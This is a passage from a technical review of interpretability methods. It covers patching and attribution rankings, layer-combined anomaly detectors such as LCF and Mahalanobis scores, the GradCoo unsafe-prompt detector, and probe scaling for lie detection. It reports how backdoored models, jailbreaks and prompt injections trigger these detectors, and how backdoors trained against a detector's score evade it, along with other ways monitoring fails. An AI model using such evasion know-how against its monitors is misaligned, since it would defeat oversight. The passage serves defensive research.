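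The errors had a clear pattern by depth. Ye counted a head as overrated if it ranked at least six places higher by gradient than by ablation, and as underrated if it ranked at least six places lower. In the sorting models, 21 of 35 overrated heads were in layer 1 and none in layer 3, while 17 of 31 underrated heads were in layer 3. Average gradient norms for the heads were 0.139, 0.172, 0.093 and 0.052 from layer 0 to layer 3. Dividing by $\sqrt{N_i}$ can't correct this trend, because all heads have the same number of parameters. The division affects only comparisons between heads and MLPs.

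Dividing each head's gradient by its layer's average would remove the trend but might not fix the ranking, because gradient norms also fell with depth in the reversal models, where the ranking worked well.

Redundancy is a separate cause of disagreement. In the sorting models, removing one overrated component lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, but removing several together lowered it by 43.8. Ye describes this as 14 times more than the individual results predict, but that figure divides the joint loss by the loss from a single component. If the group had two components, their separate losses would add up to 6.2 points and the ratio would be about 7; with four components, it would be about 3.5. The joint loss ranged from 10 to 73 points.

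No normalization can correct for redundancy, because redundancy is a property of a group of heads, not of any single score. Ablating heads one at a time underrates redundant heads, so the gradient ranking is not the only cause of the disagreement. Nanda describes a related case in GPT-2 small, where backup heads take over when another head fails. Activation patching can miss such heads because the model compensates, while attribution patching tends to flag them.

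Removing groups of heads gave opposite results on the two tasks. For reversal, accuracy fell by 36.4 points when two underrated (low-gradient) heads were removed and by 10.1 when two supposedly overrated (high-gradient) heads were removed. For sorting, it fell by 25.4 points without the high-gradient heads and 13.9 without the low-gradient ones. The sorting result is more surprising because Ye chose both groups partly by their single-ablation effects, which should make removing the low-gradient heads more damaging. However, the high-gradient figure has a standard deviation of 23.2 points, so the order could well differ between models.

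### Two directions of patching

Patching has two directions. Denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run and tests whether it is enough to restore the answer. Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run and tests whether the answer depends on the original activation. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, denoising one restores it, but noising one changes nothing. If both are necessary, noising one changes the answer, but denoising one does not restore it.

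Scores from the two patching directions, denoising and noising, can have very different ranges. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) looked for the components behind the choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. They applied EAP-IG to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open chat model with 36 layers. With the most extreme 1% at each end excluded, denoising scores reached about 1.2, while noising scores stayed between about −0.04 and 0.04. Adding the two would give a ranking determined almost entirely by denoising. In the residual stream, denoising scores were largest in layers 17 to 22 and noising scores were largest in late layers, so the choice of direction also changes which layers seem important.

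The difference in range doesn't appear to be a property of the model. In activation patching on the same kind of prompts, the two most important attention blocks had larger effects under noising than under denoising, whereas the attribution scores showed the reverse. Saturation could explain this, since noising and denoising take gradients at different starting points. In the softmax example, the two directions gave estimates that differed by a factor of about 50 for the same change. Ranking the components separately for each direction avoids mixing the two scales.

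Scores also varied by component type, and were about ten times larger for the residual stream than for attention and MLP blocks. The stream contains the differences written by all earlier blocks, so its scores shouldn't be ranked with those of individual blocks.

Despite these differences, attribution and activation patching both pointed to the attention blocks in layers 21 to 24 and the MLPs in layers 31 and 35. Activation patching ranked the attention block in layer 24 first, with a noising effect of about 0.56, where 1 would mean a complete change of preference. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also say that their methods, including probes, converge on layers 17 to 35. This is weaker evidence of agreement, because the range covers 19 of the model's 36 layers.

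They then patched the model on a related task, judging whether a goal is short-term or long-term. The attention block in layer 24 again had the largest effect of any attention block, but the most important MLPs were now mainly in layers 8 to 11 and layer 18. Those MLPs had the largest effects only when the researchers patched all token positions at once; when they patched only the last token, the largest MLP effects were in layers 27, 28 and 31.

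## Detecting abnormal or unsafe inputs with scores from several layers

A detector has to make one decision about each prompt from the activations of many layers, so it usually combines scores from different layers. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, an essay from the Alignment Research Center, gives an example of what such a detector is for. A model predicts what the cameras in a vault will show. It may predict a picture of a diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because someone will tamper with the cameras. The picture is the same in both cases, so the detector has to look for a difference in how the model arrived at it.

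### Distance from trusted data

The simplest anomaly score is the Euclidean distance $\lVert x-\mu\rVert$ between an activation $x$ and the mean $\mu$ of the activations on trusted prompts. Adding these distances over layers gives most of the weight to the layers with the largest activations. Suppose typical distances grow by 8% per layer over 28 layers, like the activation norms that Liao and colleagues measured in a vision-language model. The last nine layers then contribute 57% of the sum, or 76% if the detector adds squared distances. A prompt that is highly unusual in layer 3 can therefore score lower than one slightly unusual in layer 27.

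The Mahalanobis distance $D$ avoids this. Multiplying every activation in a layer by $c$ multiplies $x-\mu$ by $c$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ by $c^2$, so

$$c(x-\mu)^\top(c^2\Sigma)^{-1}c(x-\mu)=(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)=D^2 .$$

Its typical value depends only on the number of dimensions $d$. For new prompts from the same distribution as the trusted ones,

$$\mathbb E[D^2]=\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma)=d .$$

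If the activations are also Gaussian, the standard deviation of $D^2$ is $\sqrt{2d}$. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, $D^2$ should therefore average 4,096 in every layer, with a standard deviation of about 91.

Real activations can depart from this in several ways. Heavy tails leave the average at $d$ but increase the spread. For a multivariate t distribution with ten degrees of freedom, whose tails are somewhat heavier than a Gaussian's, the standard deviation of $D^2$ is about 2,370 instead of 91. Comparing two prompts cancels the layer averages in the sum but not the spreads, so a layer with heavy tails can dominate the sum even though its average $D^2$ is the same as in every other layer.

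A shortage of trusted examples inflates the distances. With 5,000 Gaussian examples in 4,096 dimensions, $D^2$ for new trusted prompts averages about 22,700. The inflation is the same for all layers of the same width, so their distances remain comparable. But if there are fewer examples than dimensions, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse. A pseudo-inverse ignores directions in which the examples don't vary. It normally gives every example used to fit it the same distance, so those examples are useless for setting a threshold.

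Regularization makes the covariance matrix invertible by adding a constant $\lambda$ to every variance, but it can bring the scale problem back. With $\lambda=0.01$, a deviation of three standard deviations in one dimension adds $0.09/0.02=4.5$ to $D^2$ if the standard deviation is 0.1, but $9/1.01\approx8.9$ if all activations are ten times larger. Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage instead mixes the covariance matrix with an identity matrix multiplied by the average variance. Rescaling a whole layer scales both matrices equally, so $D^2$ stays the same, but dimensions with small variances still lose influence within the layer.

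### The constant in the log-likelihood

Some detectors use the negative log-likelihood of an activation under a Gaussian instead of the Mahalanobis distance. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How is BERT surprised?*, give the identity that connects the two:

$$-\ln p(x)=\tfrac12 D(x)^2+\tfrac d2\ln(2\pi)+\tfrac12\ln\lvert\Sigma\rvert .$$

Here $\lvert\Sigma\rvert$ is the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the volume that the data occupy. Doubling every activation in a layer of 4,096 dimensions multiplies the determinant by $4^{4096}$ and so adds $4096\times\ln2\approx2{,}839$ to the negative log-likelihood, although the inputs are no more unusual and $D$ hasn't changed. In a Gaussian layer, the standard deviation of the negative log-likelihood across trusted prompts is only about 45.

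A constant added to all of a layer's scores cancels when we compare two prompts by their scores summed over layers, but it still affects comparisons between layers. A detector that takes the maximum over layers would therefore nearly always pick the layer with the largest constant.

The constant can also matter when a score is a sum over tokens. Li, Zhu and colleagues define a sentence's surprisal as the sum of its tokens' negative log-likelihoods. They compared ordinary sentences with anomalous ones, such as "The cats won't eating the food". If one sentence of a pair has an extra token, the constant doesn't cancel. In their 768-dimensional models, doubling the activations would then change the difference in surprisal between the two sentences by 532.

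To compare layers, they didn't use raw surprisal. For each layer, they took the difference in surprisal between the anomalous and the ordinary sentence of each pair, and divided the average difference by its standard deviation:

$$\text{surprisal gap}=\frac{\text{mean}(S_{\text{anomalous}}-S_{\text{ordinary}})}{\text{standard deviation}(S_{\text{anomalous}}-S_{\text{ordinary}})} .$$

For pairs with equal numbers of tokens, the subtraction cancels the constant and the division cancels any common factor. The gap measures how consistent the difference is, so a tiny difference that appears in every pair gives a large gap.

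In RoBERTa, a 12-layer language model, grammatical errors produced a gap from layer 3 or 4 onwards, while most errors of meaning (such as "The cats won't bake the food") produced one only from about layer 9. Sentences that were merely implausible produced no gap at any layer. The difference in depth may be specific to RoBERTa, since only grammatical errors produced a gap in the other two models, BERT and XLNet.

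With a full covariance matrix, the anomalous sentence of a pair had the higher surprisal in 83.0% of cases. Ignoring correlations between dimensions lowered this to 75.5%. It fell to 75.2% when every dimension was also given the same variance, which amounts to using Euclidean distance. Adjusting each dimension's scale separately therefore added only 0.3 percentage points, while accounting for correlations added 7.5. Surprisal in early layers was also strongly related to how rare a word is, so an "anomaly" there may just be an uncommon token.

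### Four ways to combine layers

*Unsupervised Layer-Wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* reports that the last layer, the usual choice for detecting unusual text, is rarely the best, and that the best layer depends on the task. Combining scores from several layers removes the need to pick one layer, but different ways of combining them can give completely different results.

Suppose the scores of three layers average 10, 10 and 100 on trusted prompts, with standard deviations of 1, 1 and 10. The first two layers' scores have a correlation of 0.9, and the third layer's scores are independent of both. Prompt P scores 12, 12 and 100, prompt Q scores 12, 8 and 100, and prompt R scores 10, 10 and 115.

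| Rule | P | Q | R | Most abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of raw scores | 124 | 120 | 135 | R |
| Maximum raw score | 100 | 100 | 115 | R |
| Sum of z-scores | 4 | 0 | 1.5 | P |
| Maximum z-score | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | P and Q |
| Mahalanobis distance of the three scores | 2.1 | 8.9 | 1.5 | Q |

The raw rules rank R first because its deviation is in the layer with the largest numbers, even though that deviation is the smallest relative to normal variation. The z-scores correct this, but summing them counts P's deviation twice because the first two layers' scores are largely redundant. The last rule, which uses the joint covariance of the layer scores, ranks Q first because two scores that normally rise and fall together have moved in opposite directions. It also treats unusually low scores as abnormal, which a sum of z-scores doesn't.

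Software libraries leave much of the choice of how to combine layer scores to the user. The detector in pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.mmahalanobis* computes a weighted sum of squared Mahalanobis distances, and the user must set each layer's weight by hand. The detectors library offers several methods, including the mean, the maximum, the average of the highest few scores and a sum weighted by depth. It uses a pseudo-inverse for the joint covariance, so the number of trusted prompts should be well above the number of layers.

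### Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) combines several of these corrections in one detector, LCF. LCF needs 200 clean prompts and no examples of attacks. It reads the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts to answer, and works in four steps.

First, it takes the difference between adjacent layers, $\delta_\ell=h_{\ell+1}-h_\ell$, which is what one layer adds to the residual stream. Second, it standardizes each dimension by its mean and standard deviation on the clean prompts and takes the norm:

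$$s_\ell=\left\lVert\frac{\delta_\ell-\mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell}\right\rVert .$$

This is a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between dimensions. A full covariance matrix for 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate from 200 prompts.

Third, LCF converts each layer's score into a z-score. Fourth, it computes the Mahalanobis distance $D$ of the vector of z-scores, using Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage to estimate the covariance matrix. For 32 layers, this matrix has only 528 distinct entries.

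The third step matters only with shrinkage, because without it the joint covariance already adjusts for each layer's spread. Suppose the scores of two independent layers have variances of 1 and 100, and shrinkage moves each variance 10% of the way towards their average. The variances become 5.95 and 95.05, so a deviation of three original standard deviations adds only 1.5 to $D^2$ in the first layer but 9.5 in the second. After z-scoring, both variances are 1, so shrinkage doesn't change them.

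LCF blocks a prompt if $D$ exceeds a threshold meant to let 90% of clean prompts through. To set it, Min and colleagues leave out one clean prompt at a time, refit the joint covariance and score the prompt they left out. In 53 of 56 backdoor tests, LCF blocked more than the intended 10% of new clean prompts. Min and colleagues attribute this to random variation with only 200 examples, but random variation should often produce rates below 10% as well as above it.

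A bias in the procedure seems a more likely cause. Each held-out prompt was still used to compute $\mu_\ell$, $\sigma_\ell$ and the averages for the z-scores. If the dimensions were independent and Gaussian, this would make its $s_\ell$ about 0.9 standard deviations lower than a new prompt's in every layer. Real dimensions are correlated, so the bias is probably smaller, but it still lowers the score in every layer.

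### What LCF detects

The main test used backdoors, which an attacker builds into a model during training so that a trigger in the prompt produces the behaviour the attacker wants. It covered seven kinds of trigger and two behaviours (negative sentiment and refusal) in four models. The table compares LCF with a version that uses only the third-from-last layer.

| Model | Attacks missed, one layer | Attacks missed, all layers | Clean prompts blocked, one layer | Clean prompts blocked, all layers |
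|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 9.7% | 9.4% | 12.1% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.2% | 0.9% | 13.9% | 15.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.1% | 0.7% | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.2% | 6.8% | 10.7% | 15.6% |

Using all layers made a large difference in only one model, where the useful signal was often in the middle layers. For Llama 3 and Qwen2.5-14B, much of each average comes from one case in which the model misbehaved even without the trigger. With those two cases excluded, LCF missed 4.2% and 1.3%, respectively. The comparison tests the value of using many layers, not of z-scoring them.

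Combining layers can also weaken a signal. For one trigger in Llama 3, the single-layer detector missed 0.5% of attacks, while LCF missed 30%. Suppose a model has 32 layers with independent Gaussian scores, and a prompt deviates by three standard deviations in one layer but is ordinary in the others. Its $D^2$ averages $31+9=40$, below the 90% threshold of 42.6. A detector using only the affected layer would easily flag the prompt.

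The advantage of using many layers is clearer against an attacker who knows about the detector. Min and colleagues trained backdoors in Llama 3 with a penalty on $D$. At a moderate penalty, the single-layer detector missed between 35% and 98.5% of attacks, depending on the trigger, while LCF missed at most 15.5%. But at a stronger penalty, LCF missed 76.5% for one trigger.

In models without backdoors, LCF also flagged 92–100% of jailbreak prompts that tell the model to play an unrestricted AI, and 65.5–99% of those with a meaningless-looking suffix optimized to defeat refusals. Harmful requests without such tricks were much harder to detect. In Llama 3, LCF flagged 27% of them, compared with 13% of clean prompts. A detector trained on labelled attacks separated these requests from clean prompts almost perfectly in the same model, so the information needed to detect them was available. LCF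 measures how unusual the model's processing of a prompt is, and that processing may not be very unusual for a plainly worded harmful request.

Prompt injections are instructions hidden in text that the model is supposed to process, such as an email. LCF flagged all injections written in ordinary language. Longer injections didn't raise the score more than shorter ones, which is evidence against length as the explanation. But in the examples shown, the injected text follows a conspicuous label that announces an instruction to the assistant, so LCF may partly be detecting the label.

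Min and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks cause their largest anomalies in early layers, injections in middle layers and backdoors in later ones. For backdoors, they compare layers by AUROC, the probability that a random abnormal prompt scores higher than a random normal one (0.5 is chance). This comparison is fair because AUROC depends only on the order of scores within a layer.

The claim about jailbreaks relies on the size of z-scores, which also depends on how much activations vary across clean prompts. Chat prompts often end with the same formatting token, so clean activations at that token may vary little in early layers, and a modest change in format could produce a large z-score there. The claim about injections is less general than the summary suggests. In three of the four models, the largest shifts for ordinary-language injections were mainly in late layers when the task was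 to answer questions about code.

### The quirky-model studies

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* joined the probe outputs of all layers and applied one Mahalanobis distance to them. It reports average AUROCs between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the probe. But every normal prompt contained the name "Alice" and every abnormal one "Bob", so a detector could succeed by recognizing the name. Johnston and colleagues used 16 names for normal prompts and 16 for abnormal ones, with different names in the trusted and test data. With the Mahalanobis distance on activations, the average AUROC was 0.82 for Mistral 7B and 0.74 for Llama 3.1 8B.

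EleutherAI doesn't give the formula it uses to aggregate scores across layers. It could be a plain sum, in which layers with heavy-tailed scores count most, or a formula that weights layers more evenly. The aggregate often beat the average layer by a wide margin. In an earlier round of experiments on Mistral, described in EleutherAI's *MAD research update*, single layers averaged 0.635 on questions about city populations, while the aggregate reached 1.000. Some of this gain comes from not having to pick a layer. On addition problems, for instance, a well-chosen single layer also reached 1.000.

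The same update appears to contain a scale confound between two kinds of score. EleutherAI used attribution scores for the attention heads as well as activations. The researchers combined the two either by averaging the anomaly scores or by joining the features before computing a Mahalanobis distance. The table gives the resulting AUROCs.

| Task | Activations | Attributions | Averaged scores | Joined features |
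|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 0.815 | 0.918 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 0.876 | 0.896 | 1.000 |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.988 | 0.666 | 0.851 | 0.997 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.568 | 0.908 | 0.909 | 0.468 |

Averaging the scores gave results close to those from attributions alone on three of the five tasks, and joining the features gave results much closer to those from activations on all five. Attribution scores probably dominate the average because they vary more. Converting both scores to z-scores before averaging would test this. Activations probably dominate the joined features because they have thousands of dimensions, while there is only one attribution per head. The researchers concluded that combining the two kinds of feature didn't significantly improve detection, but neither method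 seems to have given them equal weight.

Re-estimating the mean and covariance of the activations corrected a scale mismatch in Llama 3.1. Johnston and colleagues used a normalizing flow, a network trained to transform the original model's activations into independent numbers with a standard distribution. Scoring the transformed activations by their likelihood under that distribution gave an average AUROC of 0.58. Using the Mahalanobis distance, with the mean and covariance estimated from the trusted data, gave 0.74. On addition problems, the aggregate rose from 0.489 to 0.999. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* suggests that fine-tuning or the prompts had shifted the activations away from the standard distribution.

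Better scaling would not have fixed the main failure, which was that detection in Llama 3.1 worked well on arithmetic but was close to chance on most other tasks. For some of these tasks, the model hadn't learned to behave differently for the two groups of names, so there was little to detect. It had learned to do so for population and sentiment questions, but the aggregated Mahalanobis scores still reached only 0.491 and 0.541 because the activations for the two groups were too close together. Johnston and colleagues measured the squared distance between the group averages, divided by the total variance, and found that no detector did well where this ratio was below 0.01. Rescaling a layer doesn't change the ratio, so differences in scale can't explain the poor detection.

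Adding layers can make a detector worse. On sentiment questions, an attribution detector scored 0.809 in Llama's layer 31 but 0.322 when aggregated over layers. On science questions, the activation detector averaged 0.419 for single layers but scored 0.365 when aggregated. Over 99% of the correct answers in the trusted science data were "true", while over 99% in the test data were "false", which probably made normal prompts look abnormal in many layers at once. EleutherAI called the results on Llama discouraging and lowered the priority of further work on the method.

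### GradCoo and the size of reference gradients

Yang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Co-occurrence Analysis for Detecting Unsafe Prompts in Large Language Models*, compare gradients instead of activations. Their detector, GradCoo, computes the gradient of the loss for answering a prompt with "Sure". It compares this with the average gradients for two safe and two unsafe reference prompts. It first splits every gradient by component (attention head or MLP), divides each part by its standard deviation and takes absolute values. If $p_c$, $u_c$ and $s_c$ are the results for the tested prompt, the unsafe references and the safe references, the score of component $c$ is

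$$r_c=\frac{p_c\cdot u_c}{p_c\cdot u_c+p_c\cdot s_c},$$

and the prompt's score is the average of $r_c$ over all components.

On XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, GradCoo reached an AUPRC of 0.955 with Llama 2 7B Chat, but only 0.571 without dividing by the standard deviation. AUPRC is the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe, averaged over all levels of strictness. Random scores would give about 0.44.

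This looks like strong evidence that components with large gradients distort the result, but the formula rules that out. If all gradients in a component are ten times larger, both $p_c\cdot u_c$ and $p_c\cdot s_c$ grow a hundredfold and $r_c$ stays the same. The size of the tested prompt's gradient cancels too. The only size that matters is that of the unsafe references relative to the safe ones. If the unsafe gradient in a component is $k$ times larger, the score becomes

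$$r_c=\frac{k\,p_c\cdot u_c}{k\,p_c\cdot u_c+p_c\cdot s_c}.$$

Yang and colleagues justify the division similarly, saying that differently worded reference prompts can have different losses and therefore gradients of different sizes. So the ablation is about differences between prompts, and it involves components only because $k$ can differ from one component to another.

Even so, the drop is surprisingly large. Within one component, $k$ can't change the order of the prompts, because $r_c$ still rises as $p_c\cdot u_c$ grows relative to $p_c\cdot s_c$. It can change the order only when $r_c$ is averaged over components. If the two products are equal and $p_c\cdot u_c$ then rises by 10%, $r_c$ increases by 0.024 when $k=1$ but by only 0.0009 when $k=100$. Components with extreme values of $k$ therefore contribute almost nothing to the comparison.

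The difference in loss alone would probably not produce such extremes. If the model gave "Sure" a probability of 0.9 after safe references and almost 0 after unsafe ones, the gradient at its output would be about ten times larger for the unsafe references. This would affect all components roughly equally. A fall almost to chance suggests that $k$ differs enormously between components, or that there was another problem, such as rounding errors with very small gradients. Reporting $k$ for each component would help distinguish these explanations.

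Removing the absolute values instead lowered the AUPRC to 0.575. This result is easier to explain, because the products can then be negative, which can bring the denominator close to zero. With products of 1 and −0.9, for example, $r_c$ is 10, and one such component can outweigh many others in the average.

GradCoo may also discard useful information, because the size of the tested prompt's gradient cancels in $r_c$. A model that tends to refuse a request gives "Sure" a low probability, which makes both the loss and the gradient larger, so the gradient's size could help identify unsafe prompts. The loss on "Sure" takes less compute because it needs no gradient, and it would be a useful baseline for testing how much comparing components improves detection.

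## Probe scores from different layers

A probe learns from labelled examples of both kinds of prompt, so it can pick up differences that an anomaly detector would miss. The most common linear probe is a logistic regression. Its output is the logit $z=w\cdot h+b$, which represents log-odds. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the corresponding probabilities match the labels as closely as possible.

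The difference-of-means method needs no such training. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, subtract the average activation on negative examples, $\mu_-$, from the average on positive ones, $\mu_+$, and rescale the result to length 1:

$$s=\frac{\mu_+-\mu_-}{\lVert\mu_+-\mu_-\rVert}.$$

The projection $s\cdot h$ can then serve as a score. If every activation in the layer is $c$ times larger, $s$ stays the same and the score is $c$ times larger. Without the rescaling to length 1, the direction also grows by a factor of $c$, so the score is $c^2$ times larger. In the first example of two layers with the same signal, the average harmful prompt had an activation of 0.3 in layer A and 3 in layer B. With the unrescaled difference (0.2 in A and 2 in B) as the direction, that prompt scores 0.06 in A and 6 in B, a hundredfold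 difference.

### What rescaling a layer changes

The table shows what happens when all activations in a layer become $c$ times larger. The second column is for a direction of fixed length. The third is for a logistic regression retrained on the larger activations, without a weight penalty, until the loss stops falling.

| Quantity | Fixed-length direction | Retrained probe |
|---|---|---|
| Output | × c | none |
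| Gap between the average outputs of the two classes | × c | none |
| Length of the direction or weight vector | none | ÷ c |
| Distance from an activation to the decision boundary (the margin) | × c | × c |
| Accuracy with a threshold taken from another layer | can change | none |
| Accuracy with a threshold refitted in the layer | none | none |
| AUROC | none | none |

Using the same threshold for different layers can greatly reduce accuracy. In layer A, a threshold of 0.2 is halfway between the average scores for harmful and harmless prompts, and it classifies 84% of prompts correctly. In layer B, the same threshold catches nearly all harmful prompts but also flags 79% of harmless ones, so accuracy is only 60%. Raising layer B's threshold to 2 increases its accuracy to 84%. The AUROC is 0.92 in both layers regardless of the threshold, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

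The gap between class averages is a quick way to choose where to probe, but it is sensitive to scale. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) note this problem in *HalluTracer*, which predicts whether a statement or answer is false from attention-head outputs at the last token of the prompt. They mention a fast version of their method that picks the head with the largest raw gap in each layer. For their main experiments, they instead train a probe on every head and pick the one with the highest AUROC on the training data.

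Even when a probe is retrained for each layer, its logits often can't be safely compared across layers. If a probe separates the two classes in the training data perfectly, doubling $w$ and $b$ always lowers the loss, so no finite weights are best. Perfect separation is normal when a layer has 4,096 dimensions and the researcher has only a few hundred examples. The size of the logits then depends on whether a penalty or the end of training stops the weights from growing, and the effect of each depends on the size of the activations.

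### A fixed penalty is weaker for larger activations

Most logistic regressions add an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights:

$$\min_{w,b}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(w\cdot h_i+b,\;y_i)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example, $y_i$ its label and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. Now replace every $h_i$ by $c\,h_i$. The weights $w/c$ give exactly the same outputs as before, but their penalty is only

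$$\lambda\left\lVert\frac wc\right\rVert^2=\frac{\lambda}{c^2}\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

Training on the larger activations with penalty $\lambda$ is therefore the same as training on the original ones with penalty $\lambda/c^2$. Liao and colleagues measured norms in a 28-layer model that were 7.9 times as large in the last layer as in the first. Using the same $\lambda$ for every layer of that model would in effect penalize the first layer's probe about 62 times as heavily as the last layer's.

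The penalty does more than shrink the output. For a probe that fits a number by least squares, it multiplies the probe's weight along each principal direction of the data by

$$\frac{v}{v+\lambda},$$

where $v$ is the variance of the activations along that direction. Suppose $\lambda=1$ and a layer has three directions with variances of 100, 1 and 0.01. The factors are 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01, so the probe all but ignores the third direction. If the activations are 7.9 times larger, the factors are 1.00, 0.98 and 0.38. A probe that needs the third direction to tell lies from honest answers will work much better in the second case. Accuracy would then seem to rise with depth, although both layers carry the same information.

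A weaker penalty can lower accuracy, because it also lets the probe fit chance patterns in the training data. *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (2026) tested probes that read from the activations of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 how often a given token appeared in a list of 256 items. It varied only the penalty on probes that read the output of the first block. The smallest weight vectors that gave the exact count 50% of the time had an average length of about 1,200. Accuracy peaked at 67.1% with a length of about 2,300, then fell to 63.3% without any penalty, where the length was about 3,400. The penalty alone can change accuracy at a single layer by 17 percentage points, which is more than many of the differences between layers that researchers try to interpret.

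### Ways of equalizing the penalty

The counting study sets the penalty relative to each layer's own activations:

$$\lambda_\ell=\lambda_{\text{rel}}\,v_{\max,\ell},$$

where $v_{\max,\ell}$ is the largest variance along any direction in layer $\ell$. Since this variance grows by $c^2$ when the activations grow by $c$, the layer's scale cancels. The researchers then chose the layer and $\lambda_{\text{rel}}$ together, by accuracy on validation prompts. All three of their random seeds led to the output of the first block, where activations are usually small and a common absolute penalty would have been at its most severe. The method has a weakness where a single direction has an enormous variance, as massive activations can cause. That direction then sets the penalty for all the others, which may be far too strong for them.

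A more common remedy is to standardize each dimension by its mean and standard deviation on the training data. Rios-Sialer and colleagues do this in their study of temporal preferences, where all the probes use the same penalty. Without scaling, dimensions with a high variance would dominate the probe, because a dimension with a low variance needs a larger weight to have the same influence and so incurs most of the penalty. Rios-Sialer and colleagues instead say that the high-variance dimensions would dominate the penalty. They save the means and standard deviations with each probe, because the weights are meaningless without them. Dividing each weight by its dimension's standard deviation converts it back to the units of the raw activations.

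Standardization cancels any scale factor that a whole layer shares, but it doesn't make the penalty equally strong in every layer. It sets the variance of each dimension to 1 but doesn't standardize the variance of combinations of dimensions. If one standardized dimension carries the signal, the probe needs a weight of 1 on it, and the squared length of its weight vector is 1. If 100 dimensions carry identical copies of the signal, a weight of 0.01 on each gives the same output, and the squared length is only 0.01. The same $\lambda$ is effectively 100 times weaker in the second case. Tuning the penalty separately in each layer, on data not used in the final evaluation, corrects for both the shared scale factor and this difference in redundancy.

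Many published curves of accuracy by layer use none of these corrections. According to *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026), most earlier work trained probes on raw activations, although the variance of individual dimensions can differ substantially between layers. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested how much the penalty matters in TabPFNv2, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Probe accuracy rose sharply between layers 8 and 9. The researchers refitted the probes on 45 datasets with five penalties, the strongest 10,000 times the weakest, which has the same effect as changing the size of the activations a hundredfold. The jump was between 29 and 32 percentage points with each penalty. At layer 2, however, the strongest penalty gave an accuracy of 30.6% and the other four gave about 27.5%. This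 confound can't explain a jump of 30 points, at least in that model, but it might explain a difference of three points between two layers.

### Scale without a penalty

Even without the penalty, the scale of the activations affects the scores if training stops before the probe converges. If the activations are $c$ times larger, the gradient for the weights is also $c$ times larger, and each change in the weights has $c$ times as much effect on the output. Plain gradient descent therefore progresses as if its learning rate were $c^2$ times higher. With Adam, which largely cancels the size of the gradient, the factor is about $c$.

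*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) shows how much activation scale could affect a probe's score. The researchers trained probes, without an L2 penalty, on about 153,000 transcripts to detect statements that a model should know to be false, such as a denial of something it did earlier in the conversation. With one pass through the data, the linear probes' average validation loss fell from 0.620 at a learning rate of 0.0001 to 0.339 at 0.005. The probes were evidently still far from converged at the lower rates. At a rate of 0.005, a probe on a layer whose activations were 50 times smaller would have done about as badly as the probes trained at 0.0001, even if the layer carried the same information.

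Hollinsworth and colleagues prevent this by dividing each layer's activations by their root-mean-square norm, measured on 512 training examples. Dividing by one number per layer cancels a shared factor and, unlike standardization, keeps the relative sizes of the dimensions. But the norm includes any part of the activation that is the same for every prompt. If each activation consists of a constant vector of length 100 and a varying part of length 10, dividing by the norm shrinks the varying part to a length of about 0.1. In a layer without the constant vector, its length would be 1. Subtracting the layer's average activation first avoids this problem, and the researchers do so for one of their more complex probes.

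### Does vector length carry the signal?

All these corrections multiply a whole layer by one factor, or each dimension by its own, and a linear probe can compensate by adjusting its weights. Another option is to rescale every activation to length 1, but the factor then differs from prompt to prompt, so a linear probe can't undo it. This rescaling also removes differences in activation length between prompts, which would destroy part of the evidence if lies produced longer vectors than honest answers.

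Aparin and Gaintseva tested this in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For each layer, they trained one probe on the raw activations, one on activations rescaled to length 1, and one on the length alone. The table gives the average accuracy over the seven models.

| Task | Raw | Length 1 | Length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 73.6% | 73.7% | 54.0% |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 88.1% | 88.1% | 50.3% |
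| Toxicity (CivilComments) | 79.0% | 78.9% | 51.3% |
| Sentiment (IMDB) | 84.9% | 84.8% | 52.2% |

The first two probes differed by at most 0.9 percentage points in every model. Their curves by layer are also nearly identical, so for these concepts researchers can remove the length with little effect on the results.

The result for Gemma 2 9B is the most informative because its lengths varied the most. At three quarters of the model's depth, the standard deviation of the length at the last prompt token was 53% of its mean, compared with 6% to 9% in the other six models. Yet length alone predicted nothing in Gemma either. Gemma's raw probes were also the least accurate on every task. Rescaling to length 1 improved them only on truthfulness, by 0.8 points, so something other than the varying lengths must explain their low accuracy.

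Truthfulness may be an exception to the general pattern, since a probe on vector length alone scored above 50% in all seven models and reached 57.9% in Qwen2.5-7B. This is weak evidence, because the experiments used the same dataset for every model and the scores may all reflect the same accidental feature of it. A probe on length alone can also place only one cut-off, so it would miss a concept for which both very short and very long vectors are typical. The experiments didn't cover refusal or strategic deception.

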